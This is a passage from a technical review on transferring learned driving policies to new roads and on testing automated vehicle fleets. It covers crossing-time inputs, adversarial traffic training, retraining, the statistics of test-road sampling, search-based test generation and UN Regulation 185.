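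### Inputs based on crossing times

Road-relative inputs address a different weakness, which is that the same input values tend to mean different things on different roads. Xu and colleagues tested them with several learning vehicles. Kurzer and colleagues used a single learning car and went further by replacing the shape of the junction in the inputs with the times at which paths cross.

For each patch of the car's path, they calculate when another vehicle will arrive and leave:

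t_arrive = s_front / v and t_leave = s_rear / v

where v is the other vehicle's speed and s_front and s_rear are the distances it must travel before its front reaches the patch and its rear clears it. They cap these times at ten seconds and divide by ten. A vehicle 40 m away at 10 m/s that must travel 47 m to clear the patch gives inputs of 0.40 and 0.47, whether it comes from a side road or a slip road. If several vehicles follow one another too closely for the car to pass between them, the program treats them as one long vehicle. The size of the input therefore stays the same however many vehicles there are.

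The same inputs can describe places the car cannot see. If a building hides part of a lane, the program represents that part as a vehicle of the same length driving at the speed limit. The policy trained on the three-lane crossing with a clear view succeeded in 84.2% of runs over all thirteen scenarios, but in 71.7% when buildings blocked the view. Its rate of collisions and near-collisions fell from 9.6% to 7.4%. The extra failures came from waiting too long, as one would expect if every hidden stretch is treated as an approaching vehicle.

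Training with blocked views at the same crossing raised the success rate to 87.5%, compared with 84.1% for a hand-written rule. The car learned to creep forward until it could see, and it also did this at junctions it had not trained on. However, 11.9% of its runs ended in a collision or near-collision, a higher share than for the policy that waited.

These inputs require a map and the path each of the other vehicles will take. They also assume that those vehicles will keep their present speed, which was reasonable in the tests because the other vehicles did not react to the learning car. In a cooperative fleet, vehicles change speed in response to one another, so the predicted times change whenever one of them brakes. The method is relevant to coordination because it concerns when to go and when to wait, but nobody has shown that it works when all the vehicles make that decision at once.

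### Traffic that misjudges the car

Adversarial training makes the task harder by changing how the other vehicles behave. In its simplest form, the simulator trains nearby vehicles to make the learning car fail. They may then drive straight at it, which prepares it poorly for ordinary traffic.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, found a milder form. They first trained a group of vehicles whose rewards depend on how much each one values the others:

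reward of vehicle i = cos(cᵢ) · Rᵢ + sin(cᵢ) · (average R of the others)

R is a vehicle's own reward for driving fast without accidents. At an angle cᵢ of 0°, only the vehicle's own reward counts, at 45° its own reward and the others' rewards count equally, and at 90° only the others' rewards count. Each vehicle receives its neighbours' angles as inputs and can adjust its driving to them.

In the second stage, these vehicles stop learning, and the car whose policy is meant to transfer joins them. An adversary network chooses the angle that the surrounding vehicles receive for that car, and its reward is the opposite of the car's. The adversary can misinform the other vehicles but cannot steer them. For instance, they might cut in front of the car because the angle they received wrongly marks it as considerate. They still drive competently and try to reach their own destinations, so the task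 remains realistic.

Misinformation has a small effect compared with direct attacks. The success rate of a car trained in the cooperative traffic of the first stage fell by 2 to 6 percentage points when the adversary misinformed its neighbours, and by 36 to 89 points when the car faced vehicles trained to make it fail.

Zhang and colleagues then tested cars in kinds of traffic the cars had not trained with, on four layouts: an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout. Training with misinformed neighbours gave the highest success rate on all four. Training against direct attackers gave the worst results. But like Cherry, they tested only one policy per training method, so the ranking might change if they repeated the training.

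All four layouts were part of training, so these are tests of new behaviour on familiar roads. They show how much a change of traffic can cost by itself. The table gives success rates, in per cent, in the cooperative traffic of the first stage, for a car trained there and for one trained among vehicles that follow a simple car-following formula:

| Layout | Trained with car-following traffic | Trained with cooperative traffic | Transfer loss |
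|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 76.5 | 87.2 | 10.7 |
| Bottleneck | 52.0 | 91.2 | 39.2 |
| Merge | 64.5 | 84.8 | 20.3 |
| Roundabout | 75.0 | 87.8 | 12.8 |

The 39-point loss occurred without any change to the road, yet it is larger than many losses that researchers have blamed on layout. This suggests that training with adversarial traffic could also help with layout transfer. If vehicles on a new road behave oddly because they have misjudged a bend, nearby vehicles trained with unpredictable traffic may avoid adding mistakes of their own. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they tested only one car's policy at a time. Their method targets the interaction between vehicles and would not help a car that cannot follow the road.

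### Retraining on the new road

A policy that fails at first in a new setting may need only a little practice there. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* with a real one-tenth-scale racing car. A conventional controller followed a planned line around the track, and a learned network adjusted the controller's steering and speed within narrow limits. Each training session lasted one battery charge, or 20 to 33 minutes.

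They trained three networks on one track and moved them to another. Two of the three left the track so often that the researchers ended the test. After one more battery charge of training on the new track, all three drove well:

| Controller on the new track | Mean lap time (s) | Times off the track |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 8.62 | 0 |
| Correction moved without retraining | 8.68 | two of three runs abandoned |
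| Correction after retraining | 7.93 | 4 |
| Correction trained only on the new track | 7.97 | 6 |

The conventional controller worked on both tracks, but the correction learned on one track did not transfer to the other. Even the laps that counted were slightly slower than with no correction. Adding a learned correction to a conventional controller therefore does not guarantee transfer. This correction had only a single track to learn from, while the eco-driving correction had hundreds of approaches.

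Retrained networks were also only slightly faster than networks trained from scratch on the new track. Hildisch and colleagues report a 4.7% improvement in mean lap time, but the times they give differ by only 0.5%. The retrained networks drove more consistently and left the track less often, but they had also had twice as much training in total.

The car could practise safely because the conventional controller took over whenever the car left the track or turned too far from the planned line, and because the track had run-off space. Public roads don't have that space, and cars can't be allowed to make mistakes on them, so a fleet would need a backup controller that can already drive the new road safely, at least at low speed.

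All of this concerns one car following a road. Coordination between cars is harder to practise because the situations that require it are rare. A car on a bend gets useful experience every second, but in light traffic the four arms of a crossroads are almost never all occupied at once. A short period of retraining could therefore improve every vehicle's steering without including the kind of deadlock that later blocks the junction.

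Retraining one vehicle also changes the environment for the others. If each vehicle learns separately, their policies diverge, and two vehicles may adopt different conventions at the same junction. A shared policy avoids this, but the fleet then has to pool its experience and update every vehicle at once, so a bad update reaches all of them. The updated policy may also do worse on other roads. In the cooking game that Jha and colleagues used, brief training on one kitchen made agents better there and worse in new ones. A fleet would have to keep the old policy for other roads or continue training on them.

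The operator can remove much of this risk by retraining the policy in simulation before any vehicle reaches the new road. Togelius's general controller failed on a new track but became proficient in all ten runs after further evolution on that track. The operator would need an accurate map and a realistic model of local traffic, and errors in either could leave the policy with faults that appear only on the real road.

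### One policy or several

Whether to retrain at all depends on how much a general policy gives up. The follow-up eco-driving study states the choice as a search for the best set of at most k policies:

maximise, over sets Π of at most k policies, E_c [ max over π in Π of J(π, c) ]

The number of policies, k, can range from one shared by every road to one for each road. Jayawardana and colleagues chose one policy per city because several would add engineering work and complexity, and the computers in vehicles have limited capacity.

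A single policy trained on many variants can perform worse than separate policies trained on each one, as Cho and colleagues found for traffic lights. When they varied road length, the single policy scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for the separate policies. When they varied speed limits, the scores were 0.61 and 0.89. But the single policy did better in four of the ten problems, because training on one variant at a time often went wrong.

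Kurzer and colleagues provide the clearest comparison for driving. They trained one policy on each of two crossings and a third on both. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the rate of collisions and near-collisions in brackets. The last column shows the average over the eleven scenarios that none of the policies had trained on.

| Trained on | One-lane crossing | Three-lane crossing | Eleven new scenarios |
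|---|---|---|---|
| One-lane crossing | 87.4 (11.8) | 58.0 (41.2) | 76.9 (22.2) |
| Three-lane crossing | 85.3 (9.5) | 83.9 (10.9) | 84.1 (9.5) |
| Both | 86.2 (13.8) | 74.1 (25.9) | 86.8 (13.2) |
| Hand-written rule, no training | 100.0 (0.0) | 73.0 (27.0) | 87.9 (12.1) |

The general policy did about one point worse than the specialist on the one-lane crossing and about ten points worse than the specialist on the three-lane crossing. If all the policies were trained for the same number of steps, as the published settings suggest, the general policy had only half as much training on each crossing as the specialist did, so longer training might narrow the gap.

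On the new scenarios, the general policy succeeded more often than either specialist, but it had more collisions and near-collisions than the policy trained only on the three-lane crossing. The three-lane specialist failed more often by waiting until time ran out. An operator who cares most about avoiding collisions would choose the three-lane specialist over the general policy. The hand-written rule, which needed no training roads, had the highest success rate on the new scenarios.

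## What road tests can establish about the reliability of a fleet

Kurzer and colleagues compared their policies on eleven new scenarios, with 1,000 runs of each. These runs give a precise success rate for those eleven scenarios, but little information about other scenarios. The sample size for a claim about new roads is the number of roads tested, however often the vehicles drive on each one.

### More runs or more roads

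A policy's score varies because some roads suit it better than others, and because starting positions and traffic differ from run to run on the same road. If σ_road is the standard deviation between roads and σ_run the standard deviation between runs on one road, the average over n roads with m runs on each has a standard error of

√( σ_road² / n + σ_run² / (n · m) )

Extra runs on the same roads reduce only the error from variation between runs (σ_run), not the error from variation between roads. If both standard deviations are 0.20, twenty runs on each of three roads give a standard error of 0.118. Unlimited runs on those three roads would lower it only to 0.115, while sixty runs on sixty different roads, one on each, would lower it to 0.037. Most of Huang's 36,000 test runs were repeats on the same three new tracks.

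### What a clean record can show

For safety, the share of roads on which a policy fails usually matters more than its average score. Call that share p, and suppose a tester picks n roads independently and at random from those where the policy will be used. The probability that the policy passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

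(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Roads tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the share of roads that fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a policy has no failures on n test roads, and n is more than about thirty, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n, so reducing that limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many roads. A policy with no failures on three new tracks could still fail on more than half of similar tracks.

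To conclude with 95% confidence that a fleet fails on less than 5% of roads, a tester needs 59 test roads if the fleet fails on none of them, 93 if it fails on one and 124 if it fails on two. The tester has to choose the number in advance, because adding roads until the result looks good makes the upper limit on the failure rate too low.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure on a road, and repeated runs help with that. By the same formula, with runs in place of roads, ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision probability of up to 26% per run on that road. Repeated runs also show how failures are distributed across roads. An overall failure rate of 5% could mean that every road causes trouble in one run out of twenty, or that one road in twenty causes trouble every time. An operator can keep vehicles off a few bad roads, but that doesn't help if the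 failures are spread over every road.

Finally, the test roads must play no part in choosing the policy. A policy that fails on 5% of roads has about a 5% chance of passing a test on 59 roads by luck. If an engineer tries ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. The chance of a lucky pass also grows, though more slowly, when a team repairs its policy after each failure and tests it again on the same roads. Using a fresh set of roads for the final test avoids both problems.

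### When the test roads are not the roads of use

These limits depend on the test roads being a random sample of the roads of use, and few driving experiments have drawn their roads that way. If the test omits kinds of road that make up a share s of use, and p_limit is the limit for the kinds it includes, the limit for all roads is

(1 − s) · p_limit + s

because the policy might fail on every road of the missing kinds. Take a policy that passes 299 roads, none of them a roundabout. If 20% of the roads of use are roundabouts, the limit is about 21%, not 1%, and no number of further tests on other kinds of road can bring it below 20%. Sixty roundabouts would do far more good than another 299 junctions.

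Sampling from a list of roads also gives each road equal weight, although vehicles use some much more than others. If a policy fails at 5% of junctions and those junctions carry 30% of the traffic, 30% of all crossings take place where it fails. Testers who pick junctions in proportion to their traffic can put a limit on the share of crossings, rather than of junctions, where the policy fails. Two scenes from one street, or one track driven in both directions, provide less evidence than two independent tests.

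An operator may not need to sample intersections in a small operating area. Salt Lake City has 282 intersections in *IntersectionZoo*, fewer than the sample needed to establish a 1% limit, so an operator could simulate all of them. The result would depend on how closely the simulated intersections match the real ones, and it would not apply to another city.

### What several vehicles add

Suppose each of five vehicles fails on 5% of roads. If they fail independently of one another, the probability that at least one fails on a given road is

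1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

If all five vehicles run the same policy and always fail together, they fail on only 5% of roads, but each failure stops the whole group.

| Vehicles that fail on a road | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% of roads | 95% of roads |
| One | 20.4% | 0% |
| Two | 2.1% | 0% |
| Three or four | 0.1% | 0% |
| All five | about 1 road in 3 million | 5% |

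The average success rate per vehicle is 95% in both columns, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. Independent failures do more damage where one stopped vehicle blocks all the others, because they affect 23% of roads. Shared failures are worse where the other vehicles can drive round a stopped one, because a recovery crew can deal with one stranded vehicle much more easily than with five.

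Vehicles in a homogeneous team tend to fail in the same way because they have the same sensors and the same network. If that network mistakes the outer edge of a tight bend for an obstacle, each vehicle that reaches the bend receives nearly the same readings and makes the same mistake. Huang cites earlier work in which homogeneous teams were more robust to the failure of an individual. That is plausible when one vehicle breaks down, since any other can take its place, but a replacement does not help when the fault is in the policy they all share.

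Real teams fall somewhere between the two columns, since vehicles start in different places and meet different neighbours. Let q(c) be the probability that a vehicle fails on road c, and p its average over all roads. If two vehicles fail independently once the road is given, then

P(both fail) = p² + Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q between roads. Differences in difficulty are therefore enough to make failures coincide. Suppose a vehicle fails 90% of the time on 4% of roads and about 1.5% of the time on the rest, which still averages 5%. Two vehicles then both fail on 3.3% of roads, 13 times as often as with independent failures. All five fail on 2.4%.

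The formula also applies to mixed fleets, to the extent that their policies perform poorly on the same roads. Buying vehicles from several makers would therefore reduce shared failures but not eliminate them. Vehicles with different conventions for who goes first could also get in each other's way.

Shared failures also reduce the effective sample size. Testing five vehicles with the same policy on each of 59 roads provides 59 tests of the roads, not 295. Counting 295 would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%, when the evidence supports only 5%. The limit also applies only to the group size and traffic tested, so a clean record with five vehicles does not establish how ten would perform.

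Shared failures have the practical advantage of being easy to reproduce. A single test on the right road reveals the fault for the entire fleet, and one update can remove it. However, it is difficult to find that road before the fleet drives on it.

### Searching for roads that break a policy

If one road in a thousand makes a driving policy fail, a random sample of 300 roads has only a 26% chance of including such a road. Search-based testing deliberately searches for roads that cause failures. It uses the same kind of evolutionary algorithm that can train a driving policy, but evolves the roads while keeping the policy fixed.

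Müller (2018), in *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an evolutionary algorithm to test lane keeping. The program builds roads from segments, has a simulated car drive them, and scores each road by how far the car strays from its lane. It then combines roads that caused large deviations, replaces some of their segments, and repeats the process. Müller kept the roads flat and of fixed width, with one lane in each direction. The evolved roads exposed more failures than randomly generated ones, and networks with intersections exposed more than single roads.

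Annual software-testing tool competitions have compared road generators of this kind since 2021. Each generator gets the same computing time to find roads on which a car leaves its lane, and the organisers also consider how varied those roads are. Deeper, a 2021 entry that *PAFOT* (2024) cites, used multi-objective search, which pursues several goals at once.

Test roads need variety because a search that finds one tight double bend can spend the rest of its time producing near copies. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes how results can cluster in a small part of the input space, and adds novelty search to spread them out. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses MAP-Elites, which divides possible roads into cells by features such as curvature and keeps the most difficult road it finds in each cell. The resulting map shows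 where a driving model has trouble, which is more useful for repairs than a long list of similar failures.

A test can also vary the traffic. EvoDriver, which Zilberman, Chan and Cheng of Michigan State University presented in April 2026, evolves the controller of a second vehicle that drives near the automated one. It uses novelty search, which rewards controllers for drawing responses from the automated vehicle unlike those seen before, rather than for reaching a fixed goal such as causing a crash. The researchers argue that a search with a fixed goal finds only the kinds of failure its designer thought of. In several traffic scenarios, EvoDriver exposed undesirable behaviour, including edge cases that they say other tests might miss.

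### Why the number of failures is not a failure rate

When a search favours roads that resemble earlier failures, its results cannot be used to estimate how often roads fail. Finding 200 failing roads in 1,000 attempts does not show that 20% of roads fail, and all 200 might share one bend that is rare outside the simulator. A search that finds no failures does not support the limits in the table above either, since it may have covered mostly easy roads.

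Counts can be turned into rates if the tester knows how likely the test was to generate each road. With fᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ · p(cᵢ) / q(cᵢ)

where p(c) is now the probability of meeting road c in use and q(c) the probability that the test generates it. A road that the test generates a hundred times as often as it occurs counts for a hundredth of a failure. This works for a generator with fixed probabilities. In an evolutionary search, the chance of generating a road depends on everything the search has found so far, so q is generally unknown.

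A simpler method is to use the search to find faults, then use a map to estimate how much of the road network they affect. If the search shows that a policy fails at sharp bends after long straights, an engineer can count such bends in the operating area. Finding 12 among 4,000 road sections would suggest that this fault affects about 0.3% of them. Other faults could raise the total share of affected sections.

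Most search-based testing evaluates a single vehicle. Leaving a lane is easy to detect and clearly the fault of the car that left it, but deciding which of two automated cars caused a collision takes some judgement. Testing several vehicles also adds starting positions and arrival times to the search and makes each simulation take longer. In EvoDriver, the second vehicle is part of the test rather than a partner with the same policy. *EvoEye* (2026) cites one exception, STCLocker, a 2025 tool that tests whether automated vehicles avoid deadlock.

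A road search for cooperative fleets could use the difference between lone and group driving as its fitness:

D(c) = J_alone(π, c) − J_group(π, c)

Both scores are averages per vehicle. A bend that no vehicle can follow makes both scores low, so D is small and the search moves on. D is large where each vehicle manages alone but the group collides or gets stuck, a failure that lane-keeping tests cannot reveal. Some of the roads the search finds may be too cramped for any group, so each would need checking with a policy trained for that road.

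### A test that would identify the cause

No experiment so far has combined all the comparisons needed to explain why a group's score drops on new roads, though the protocol needed is not especially large. Researchers would use the same scoring rule in training and testing, preferably one that ends a vehicle's run at its first collision, and record what each vehicle hit. They would draw 59 test roads at random from a described set and keep them out of training.

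To support a claim about a training method rather than one particular policy, researchers also need to test several policies from separate training runs. Cherry's comparison tested only one policy from each regime.

Each of the ten policies drives every road ten times alone, then ten times in a group in light traffic, then ten times in a group in heavy traffic. That makes 300 runs per road. The total, including the training road, is 18,000 runs, half as many as Huang carried out.

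Varying traffic and layout separately matters because their effects need not simply add up. Invented group scores show how:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Training road | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| New road | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The new layout lowers the score by 0.10 in light traffic, and heavy traffic lowers it by 0.20 on the familiar road. If these effects simply added, the score on the new road in heavy traffic would be 0.60. It is 0.35, so the combination lowers the score by a further 0.25, perhaps because the vehicles' convention for who goes first fails only when every arm of a junction is occupied. An experimenter who measured only the familiar road in light traffic (0.90) and the new road in heavy traffic (0.35) might blame the layout for the entire drop.

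The remaining comparison is a road-specific policy for each road where the transferred policies fail. For twenty such roads and three training runs each, this takes sixty training runs. Policies that train as quickly as those of Xu and colleagues would need about two and a half days on one computer. The scores then point to a cause for each road:

| Transferred policy alone | Transferred policy in a group | Road-specific policy in a group | Most likely cause |
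|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The transferred policy cannot follow this road |
| High | Low | High | Its coordination does not transfer |
| High | Low | Low | Coordination here is too hard for this training method or these sensors |
| Low | Low | Low | The road itself may be too hard to follow; a lone run of the road-specific policy would check |

A road in the top row may also have a coordination problem that poor road-following hides.

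The researchers should publish the results for every road, not just the averages. Readers could then see whether the roads where vehicles failed have something in common, and whether the vehicles failed one at a time or together. A city with many roundabouts could also give the results from roundabouts more weight and calculate a failure rate for its own streets.

### Limiting vehicles to stated roads

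Regulators deal with unfamiliar roads mainly by requiring makers to state where a vehicle can drive itself. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, along with identical rules under a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the organisation received the text on 28 July, and the regulation counts as adopted only after a six-month period for objections. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027. Under the other agreement, each country must decide how to bring the rules into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

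The draft of those rules requires makers to describe an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is intended to work. These include geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and other traffic, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The maker must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor its vehicles once they are in service. But the draft sets no numerical performance requirements, so a maker has to persuade the authority that its test roads represent the stated domain. If the maker defines that domain by road type, a newly built roundabout could fall inside it without a separate test, but if the domain is a list of streets, the maker would have to extend it first. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a standard vocabulary for describing domains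 among the items missing from the first version. The forum will not vote on guidance for interpreting the rules until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).
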